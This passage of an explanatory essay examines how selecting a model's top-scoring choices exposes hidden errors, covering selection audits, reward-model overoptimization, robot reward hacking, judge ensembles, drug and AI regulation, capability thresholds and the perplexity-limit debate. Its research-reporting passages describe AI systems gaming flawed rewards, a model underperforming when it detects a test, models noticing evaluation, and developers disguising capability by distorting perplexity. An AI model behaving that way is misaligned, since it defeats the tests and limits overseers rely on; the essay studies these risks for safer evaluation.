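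Selection can still be very useful. Suppose the recipes really differ, with an average ignition temperature of 200°C and a standard deviation of 20°C, and the model's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. The winner of 1,000 would have a predicted temperature of about 272°C and a real one of about 258°C. That is an excellent recipe, and the overestimate does harm only if someone designs the battery around 272°C. The company could correct for it by shrinking each prediction's distance from the average by a fifth, which is the share of the variance in predictions that comes from error. This makes the predicted temperature realistic, but it doesn't change which recipe wins, and it relies on knowing how the errors behave among the highest predictions, where the company has the least data.

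### From 1% of candidates to 63% of choices

For a safety decision, the chance of a serious error often matters more than its average size. Suppose the model seriously overrates 1% of recipes, by more than some margin the company has set. A pool of 100 recipes contains at least one of these with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If seriously overrated recipes always score above the rest, the company will choose one 63% of the time. In general, when a share p of candidates is seriously overrated, the chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates is one of them can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. It can also be zero, if the model overrates only bad recipes and their inflated scores are still below the top score. People who search for a detector's errors have the same effect, because errors that are rare among ordinary cases become common among the cases they find.

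Ordinary random testing therefore requires a very large number of tests to work as a safeguard. To guarantee that at most 1% of choices from pools of 100 are seriously overrated, the company would have to show that the model seriously overrates at most about one recipe in 10,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure.

### The experiments

To find out how often models choose badly in practice, Ma and Zhao used three tasks in which the true value of every candidate is known, because researchers had trained and scored a model for each one. The regret of any choice can therefore be calculated exactly. In two of the tasks, the candidates are settings for training small prediction models on medical data, 1,152 in one and 576 in the other, and in the third they are 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks.

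Ma and Zhao fitted 432 models of six types to these tasks, with varying amounts of training data. Half of the models learned from a representative sample of candidates. The rest learned only from the worse half of candidates, as happens when people use past designs to look for better ones. Each model then repeatedly chose a candidate from pools of 100. The table shows how closely two measures tracked the resulting regret. A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking the models by the measure gives exactly the same order as ranking them by regret, and 0 means that the measure gives no information about that order. The audit measures how often a fresh random candidate is clearly better than the one the model chose.

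| Task | Training data | R² | Audit, large budget | Audit, 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings | Representative | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1,152 settings | Worse half | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 576 settings | Representative | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 576 settings | Worse half | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 15,625 designs | Representative | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 15,625 designs | Worse half | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

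R² was a reasonable guide on the first task but a poor one on the third, and a user could not have known this from R² alone.

The audit's high correlations are less impressive than they look. The audit has the model choose from random pools and checks its choices, which is also how Ma and Zhao measure regret, so with enough rounds the two are bound to agree. They admit this, and call the result "calibration, not clairvoyance". The 120-round column is fairer evidence, because a company might be able to run that many rounds and the pools are drawn separately from those used to measure regret. The audit still beats R² in every row of that column.

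The clearest evidence against random testing comes from two linear models that Ma and Zhao built by the same method for the same task. In random tests, the models seriously overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When they chose from pools of 1,000, one never picked a seriously overrated candidate and the other always did. Some other types of model seriously overrated as many as a third of all candidates but almost never chose one from a large pool, because the candidates they overrated were rarely near the top of the ranking.

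Conformal ranges, whose guarantee covers an average over new cases, fail in the same way. Ma and Zhao used 120 random candidates to set a lower bound for each prediction. The true value should fall below this bound at most 20% of the time. For new random candidates, it did so 12–23% of the time across 16 combinations of model and task. For candidates selected from pools of 100, the rate ranged from 0% to 99%.

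Some models may have warning signs that are easier to obtain. Among 60 linear models fitted to the first task, those that would go badly wrong in large pools tended to give their highest scores to candidates far from their training data. This distance separated bad models from good ones with an AUROC of 0.97. It did not help among 60 models built from decision trees, but only seven of those were bad, so the evidence is weak.

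All three tasks are small, and none involves a chemical, a machine or a safety risk. The results show that selection can cause severe failures in ordinary models, but they don't give a failure rate for, say, a model that chooses electrolytes. Evidence from larger projects is harder to interpret. Ma and Zhao point to a model that screened millions of possible crystals, and an automated laboratory that used its rankings and reported dozens of new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known. This supports checking a model's top choices, but selection didn't cause all the mistakes, because some happened in the laboratory.

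*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a larger test on a task that AI companies perform in practice. A language model judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer was selected. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Yet its choices captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking the judge to compare the two directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The problem was mostly that the scores were weak and coarse,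 not that the judge extremely overrated some answers, but the overall correlation didn't reveal this problem either.

### Auditing the model's choices

If the problem is that the cases the decision selects are not typical, the obvious remedy is to test those cases. Ma and Zhao propose the following audit.

1. Fix the model, the source of candidates, the size of the pool and the amount of overrating that counts as a failure.
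2. Draw a fresh pool of candidates at random from that source.
3. Let the model choose, exactly as it will in use.
4. Measure the chosen candidate directly, and record whether the model seriously overrated it.
5. Repeat with a new pool.

Each round independently tests whether the selected candidate fails, so the rule of three applies. About 300 rounds without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This takes 300 measurements, where random testing of candidates would need about 30,000. The size of each pool doesn't affect the number of measurements, because the company measures only the winner.

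Often the company should measure the recipe it ends up choosing instead of relying on an audit. Ma and Zhao advise reporting only measured values, and one measurement per decision takes little work compared with measuring the whole pool. The audit is for decisions that people want to make without that measurement, for instance because there are thousands of them or because measuring takes too long.

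A clean audit limits how often the model seriously overrates the candidate it picks, but that candidate could still be far from the best available. To show that the pick is close to the best, Ma and Zhao compare it with one fresh random candidate in each round and measure both. A pool of 100 gives about 100 chances for a better candidate to appear, so the failure rate per comparison has to be about 100 times lower than the rate the company wants to guarantee. Even a modest guarantee, that the model misses a clearly better candidate in at most 10% of pools, takes about 3,000 clean rounds, or 5,990 measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that any such audit needs a number of measurements that grows at least in proportion to the pool size. But the minimum they prove for this example is only about 110 measurements, so a design that needs far fewer than 5,990 may be possible.

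For safety, a company usually needs a candidate that is good enough rather than the best one, and the audit can support that more directly. The company audits 120 winners and takes the 12th lowest measured value as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. In the 16 combinations where conformal floors failed on up to 99% of winners, floors set this way failed on 4–15%. This method allows a weak model to pass with a low, valid floor, but a 20% limit is much too loose for a fire risk, and a stricter limit takes proportionally more rounds.

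When a model fails its audit, the selected cases, which have the highest predictions, are also the best ones to correct first. In an artificial test, Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions, inflated some of them, and then corrected them one measurement at a time. Starting with the highest predictions restored a passing result after 50 to 530 corrections, while going in random order had not done so after 6,400.

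### Why approval lapses

A passed audit applies only to the fitted model that was tested, choosing from pools of the same size and source. Retraining changes the scores, and a small change near the top of the ranking can change which candidate wins. The two linear models that failed in 0% and 100% of selections were trained with the same recipe, so a company that retrains an approved model can't assume the new version will behave like the old one.

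A change in the candidates can also invalidate the result. If a share β of the candidates comes from somewhere new, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate can rise by up to Nβ, where N is the pool size. With pools of 100, a 3% change is enough for the guarantee to allow a failure rate of 100%. The actual failure rate may rise much more slowly. When Ma and Zhao mixed more weak designs into the pools of network designs, the failure rate of old floors didn't pass the 20% limit until the mix had changed by about 20%. But they tested only one direction of change, and a company usually can't measure how far its candidates have drifted. A fresh audit restored a valid floor in all 48 cases, and it takes 120 measurements, the same number as the original.

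The new audit has to use real measurements. Ma and Zhao describe a procedure that records a model's predictions as if they were data, when the model gives the worse of two candidates the higher value. Each round adds another copy of the same wrong predictions, so the calculated uncertainty shrinks until the procedure certifies the worse candidate without measuring anything. A milder version happened in their experiments, where a search that used a biased model without checks reported a value of 0.43 for a choice worth 0.34.

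### Training an AI system against a reward model

AI developers use this kind of selection on a very large scale when they train a system with a *reward model*, a learned model that scores the system's behaviour in place of a person. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it works as a search through possible behaviours for the ones the reward model scores highest.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low test error guarantees that the trained system will behave well. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst. If the reward model's reference data include every possible action in every situation, however rarely, then a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. In the most favourable case, the condition is

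ε < L × D_min / √2

Here ε is the average error as a share of the full range of rewards, L is the highest regret the developer will accept, and D_min is the share of the reference data that contains the rarest combination of situation and action. If that share is one in a million and the accepted regret is 10%, the average error must be below about 7 parts in 100 million. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest would be far less common than one in a million. Fluri and colleagues show that their limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so a better proof could not make the guarantee practical.

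For any fixed error, some realistic reference data still allow high regret. Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would rarely appear in the reference data. Suppose such answers make up 0.05% of the data and the developer accepts an average error of 0.1%. The reward model could then overrate them by more than the full range of rewards and still pass its test, and training would push the chatbot towards them. Collecting different data doesn't necessarily help. If there are more than 1,000 separate ways to behave badly, they can't each make up 0.1% of the data, so at least one is rare enough for a large error to go unnoticed.

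### What regularization changes

Developers usually add *regularization*, a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour. Fluri and colleagues prove that a regularized system will end up better than it started if the test error is low enough, but that high regret remains possible if some bad behaviour is rare enough at the start.

The usual form of the penalty explains why. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) its score and λ the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a new probability proportional to

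π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, λ is 0.1, and a harmful answer starts with a probability of one in a million. If the reward model scores that answer at about 2.4, it will make up half of all answers, even if every other answer scores 1. An answer 1,000 times rarer would need a score of about 3.1 to do the same. So as the harmful answer gets rarer, the required error grows very slowly, while the effect of that error on the average test error shrinks almost in proportion to the answer's probability.

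Capping the reward model's scores between 0 and 1 helps a lot, because no answer can then become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common as it was. The one-in-a-million answer could reach at most about 2%. That might still be too much for a very harmful answer, and the cap doesn't help with errors on behaviour that is already common.

### The robot that opens the wrong drawer

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their results are worst cases. The results show that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that developers are likely to end up with one. They also depend on training finding the behaviour with the best score, which real training may never do.

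*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case against worrying about every error. It shows, in a simplified model of training, that an error in scoring a very unlikely answer has almost no effect, because the system gives that answer too rarely to learn much from the score. An answer that scores below the system's current average generally doesn't become more common, even if its score is wrong. Some errors even help, because a wrongly low score for a mediocre answer can keep the system from settling on that answer before it finds a better one.

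This is a good reason to think the emoji answer would often stay rare. But the protection weakens with longer training, because an answer has to be exponentially rarer for the proof to cover it. The results also don't show that the usual test score is reliable. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and the reward models' accuracy at ranking answers had a correlation below 0.4 with the improvement after training. Adjusting the accuracy to ignore harmless errors usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

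The more practical danger is an error on behaviour that is already fairly common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When they rewarded the robot for completing the task instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

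A developer could easily have missed this, because Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850 and the success rate rose during training. But most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and these are easy to score. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.539, hardly better than chance. Training therefore replaced the feeble attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The same thing happened on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts before training to 24.2% after training against Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on real completion. Each figure comes from 120 attempts, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

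Luo and colleagues also offer a check for use before training. Developers run the untrained system many times, sort the results into outcomes, and compare the average score of each bad outcome with the scores of the outcomes it could replace. A bad outcome that scores higher will probably become more common with training. In a task where a robot stacks cubes, the check predicted more wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Training then raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies. Like Ma and Zhao's audit, it uses the system that will do the selecting, but it can find only bad outcomes that someone has defined and that already occur often enough to score.

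### When nobody can check the choice

Every audit of this kind needs direct measurements, which aren't always possible. A battery maker can heat a small sample of electrolyte in a sealed chamber, but a company can't let an AI system try to disable its own safeguards on a live network. An indirect test, such as a simulation, is also a proxy, and it may miss exactly the errors that affect the model's choices.

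*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that simulating a language model's use before release gave informative estimates of how often it later misbehaved. These estimates were better than those from past conversations chosen for being difficult. This is encouraging for misbehaviour that people can recognise and that happens often enough to count, but much less so for a rare catastrophe or strategic deception, where nobody has reliable labels.

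Averaging the scores of several models acting as judges can substitute for a direct check only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that the effective number of judges follows the same formula as the effective sample size of related tests. Ten judges with equally variable errors and an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Averaging doesn't remove a shared error, so selection then favours answers that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect such an error from the judges' scores alone. Close agreement might mean that the judges are right or that they are wrong together, and finding out which requires an outside source of truth.

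A company that can't get one can still reduce the risk by selecting less strictly on the model's predictions. Suppose it has 100 recipes, of which the model seriously overrates 1% on average, and it picks at random from the 50 with the highest predictions instead of taking the top one. The chance of picking a seriously overrated recipe is then at most 2%, however the errors are distributed, while for the top recipe it could be as high as 63%. The random pick will be a worse recipe on average, though. In the earlier example with 1,000 recipes, the top recipe would actually ignite at about 258°C, while a random pick from the top half would average about 214°C. Picking from the top tenth would average about 231°C, with at most a 10% chance of serious overrating. The company still needs a trustworthy estimate of the 1%, but it can get that from random tests without building anything the model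 recommends.

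## How regulators and AI developers set the standard

A company deciding whether to trust its own model can weigh these problems case by case. But a regulator has to tell many companies in advance what they must show, and an AI developer that promises to stop at a certain level of danger has to say how it will recognise that level. Regulators' and developers' rules differ mostly in how much they leave to judgement.

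### Drug submissions in the United States

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is draft guidance for companies that use a model to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It draws on the agency's experience with more than 500 submissions that included AI components since 2016 (FDA's announcement of the draft). It doesn't cover the use of models to discover drugs. It isn't binding yet because FDA hasn't finalised it. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in October, still calls it a draft.

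FDA does not approve a model in general. It considers the model in one *context of use*, meaning the specific question the model helps to answer and the part its output plays in the answer. The company works through seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
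6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

*Model risk* here is a rating from low to high, not the sum of money that Di Francesco and colleagues calculated for welds. It combines judgements of *model influence* (how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be). The higher the rating, the stricter the standard the model has to meet and the more the company has to tell FDA.

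The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical Drug A, which causes a life-threatening reaction in some people. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. It would use only the model to decide who goes home, so the model's influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from medical help, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. Because both are high, the model risk is high.

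The draft sets no minimum accuracy for such a model and no minimum number of test cases. Suppose the model classes 300 participants from an earlier trial as low risk, and none of them had the reaction. By the rule of three, up to 1% of such people could still have it. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 low-risk participants without a reaction, more than many trials enrol. Drug A has unusually good reference data because the hospital monitored everyone, including the people who would have been sent home under the model. The company will know less about those people once the model is in use.

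In the other example, a camera system checks whether each vial of an injectable Drug B contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by another method, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

That rating seems right for faults that affect a whole batch but too generous for faults in single vials, because the camera is the only check on vials the manufacturer doesn't measure. If 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, the chance that the sample includes an underfilled vial is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.

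In step 4, FDA asks the company to give a confidence interval for every performance estimate and to test on data independent of its development data, for instance from a different trial or health system. The company should also explain how well the test data match the intended use, and describe how accurate the method used to determine the "true" answers is. If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate the two together.

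When the evidence falls short, the company can collect more data or change the model. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, add controls, or use the model for a less demanding purpose. For Drug A, a doctor could review each low-risk classification, or participants could go home after 12 hours instead of immediately. Parker similarly advises looking for a purpose the model is adequate for.

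### Chemicals and the stated domain

The five OECD principles for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure are much shorter. A model offered to a regulator should come with

1. a defined endpoint, such as the concentration that kills half of a group of fish in 96 hours
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its training data, how stable it is when some of those data are left out, and how well it predicts new cases
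5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible.

The principles don't set a required level of accuracy. They have more force in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which lets a company submit a prediction in place of a laboratory test only if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, the result is adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company documents the method. A high average score can't make up for a substance outside the domain. FDA instead asks the company to explain how well its test data fit, and weighs that explanation.

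The weakness is that the model's developer usually sets the boundary of its domain. A wider domain makes the model useful for more substances but less reliable near the edge, and the five principles don't limit how much reliability the developer may give up. The fifth principle helps a little, because a toxicologist who knows the mechanism can reject a prediction for a chemical that acts in another way, even if its molecule resembles those in the training data.

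### "Appropriate" accuracy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers a much wider range of models. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes education and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical scanner, that already needs outside approval under EU safety law. In Article 15, accuracy means how well the system does its job, which may have little to do with the share of answers it gets right.

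*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that the Act leaves to the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. Its example is a model that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The provider chooses which measures to report. One skin cancer app advertises 99.8% accuracy, which means little in the general population because melanoma is so rare.

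The provider also chooses how to combine the measures. A popular combination is the *F1 score*, which is built from *recall*, the share of melanomas the model finds, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one melanoma model has a recall of 95% and a precision of 20%, and another has 60% and 25%. Their F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.35, so the second looks slightly better. Yet among 1,000 people with melanoma, the first model misses 50 and the second misses 400. The first model also raises 2,000 more false alarms, but that is fewer than six for each extra melanoma it finds, which most patients would surely accept. The score can be adjusted to give recall more weight, and with a common setting (β = 2) the first model scores 0.54 and the second 0.47. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the effect of β is hard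 to interpret, and an auditor who sees only the final number would struggle to work out what the provider had valued.

Then the provider chooses the test set. A cluster-based split that keeps all of a patient's pictures together makes it harder to get the right mix of ages, skin types and cameras in each part of the data. A test set can also have the right shares of women and Black patients but hardly any Black women.

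The last choice is how well the model must perform. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should do better than dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. A provider that compares the model with dermatologists must also decide whether to use the average dermatologist or the best one.

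The Act requires the provider to list and justify its measures, and to report accuracy for particular groups of people. Most providers assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy but had not adopted one when the paper appeared. According to the paper, the standard will probably describe procedures without settling the hard choices.

Such an open rule is defensible because no single figure could suit both a melanoma detector and a system that marks exams, and a figure written into law would soon be out of date. But an open rule can still specify who has to prove what. British safety law is also open-ended, yet an employer who omits a further precaution must show that the burden of taking it would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The word "appropriate" sets no such test, so a provider could meet the documentation requirements while making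 a bad choice, until an authority or a court rejects it.

As adopted, the Act applies these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products, which would include most melanoma detectors, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The first fines, of up to €15 million, may therefore come later than August 2027, the date the paper gives.

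### Capability thresholds

Regulators mostly ask whether a model does its job well enough, but developers of the most advanced AI systems also have to ask whether it is too good at something dangerous. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, some developers have published frameworks that name certain capabilities in advance, such as helping people make a biological weapon, and link test results to decisions about development and release. A model that reaches one of these *capability thresholds* needs stronger safeguards.

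The tests range from written questions to simulations of an attack, such as the novice biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Because such trials are slow, developers rely heavily on quicker tests that a dangerous model should pass. If a new model fails them, the developer concludes that it is below the threshold.

How good that argument is depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the test. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model has the capability. If a model that has it fails the test 10% of the time, and a model without it fails 90% of the time, then after a failed test the chance is

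(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

But a capable model might fail the test half the time, because the evaluators don't know how to bring out its full ability or because it performs below its ability when it detects the test. The chance then falls only to 12%. Nobody can measure this failure rate without a model already known to have the capability.

Developers also run out of tests that their models fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some limit, and that a benchmark can't show this once models do well on it. One suggestion is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. A developer can also stop trying to prove that a model is below the threshold and apply stricter safeguards instead. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because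 it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. This seems right, since adding unnecessary safeguards usually does less harm than leaving out necessary ones.

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change.

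That doubt has some basis. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before an upgraded model began solving one after another. If ability in biology improved as suddenly, tests of the previous model would give little warning. Testing the new model could still catch the change before release if the test was hard enough and someone had thought to test for that ability.

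### The case for limiting perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a yardstick that doesn't require anyone to guess the dangerous ability beforehand. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward it for completing tasks. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the *loss*:

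L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction, and e⁻ᴸ is the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's results on a sample of its code that the models had not trained on. The probabilities below assume natural logarithms, which are standard.

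| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solve long-standing mathematics problems |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The best argument for this measure is that it has stayed useful while successive benchmarks became obsolete. Giving GPT-2 a modern test would make little sense, but perplexity can be used to compare it with the latest model. Pachocki also stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear in the next range of loss, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity would also make developers pause before dangers that capability tests miss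 because nobody thought to list them.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

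### The case against

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The main one is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

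| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, although their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. The capability score is an aggregate, and *Epoch AI*, a short profile of the organisation behind the original index, notes that Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on private benchmarks. But gaps of 15.5 and 22 points at almost the same loss are too large to attribute to how the score is constructed.

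In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about two under a limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once companies could improve their models only in ways the limit allowed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise thinks the measure misses at least half the picture. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and has fallen quickly only since then.

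Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, so it would comply with any limit. A subtler change could also be enough. If a developer made a model with a loss of 0.76 give the correct token a probability of one in 100 million, instead of one half, in 1% of places, its loss would rise by about 0.18, to 0.94, and it would appear worse than GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training methods and data, and to retrain the model briefly to check for hidden abilities.

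Kaplan also worries that a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. On Anthropic's automated tests, its models with more pretraining misbehave less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes those scores harder to trust. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or one company broke it.

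Kaplan would rather combine capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

Kaplan seems clearly right that loss is a poor measure of how capable a finished model is, but a limit could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues accept nearly all of these criticisms and still favour a limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and give companies a first standard to improve on. They think an outside body could easily build a shared test set, which would solve the problem of companies measuring perplexity on different data. The two companies also disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki always meant to include other measurements. A low loss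 is a good reason to demand more safeguards, but o3 shows that the other tests are still needed when the loss is high.

### The rules side by side

None of these rules sets a numerical accuracy requirement for a model. The perplexity proposal could provide one, but there is no agreed value yet. The rules also don't specifically require a test of the cases the model selects. FDA comes closest, because its list of suitable measures includes the share of negative results that are correct. For Drug A, that is the share of people sent home who don't have the reaction.

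| Rule | Required accuracy | Amount of evidence | Target | Similarity | Critical region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Stricter when model risk is higher | Confidence intervals, but no minimum number of cases | The question and context of use, with a check on the reference method | Company explains how test data fit the intended use and watches for change | Serious consequences raise the model risk, but no separate score |
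| OECD principles | Not stated | Measures of fit, stability and prediction, but no minimum | A defined endpoint | A stated applicability domain | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "Appropriate" to the system's purpose | Provider decides and documents | The system's intended purpose | Test data must represent the intended use | Accuracy for particular groups of people |
| Developers' capability thresholds | Developer names the capability in advance | Developer decides | A dangerous capability, often through substitute tests | Simulated attacks imitate the real task | Only the dangers on the developer's list |
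| Perplexity limit (proposed) | A limit nobody has set yet | So far, a small sample of one company's code | General capability before reinforcement learning | No shared test set yet | Not measured, though a pause would cover unlisted dangers |
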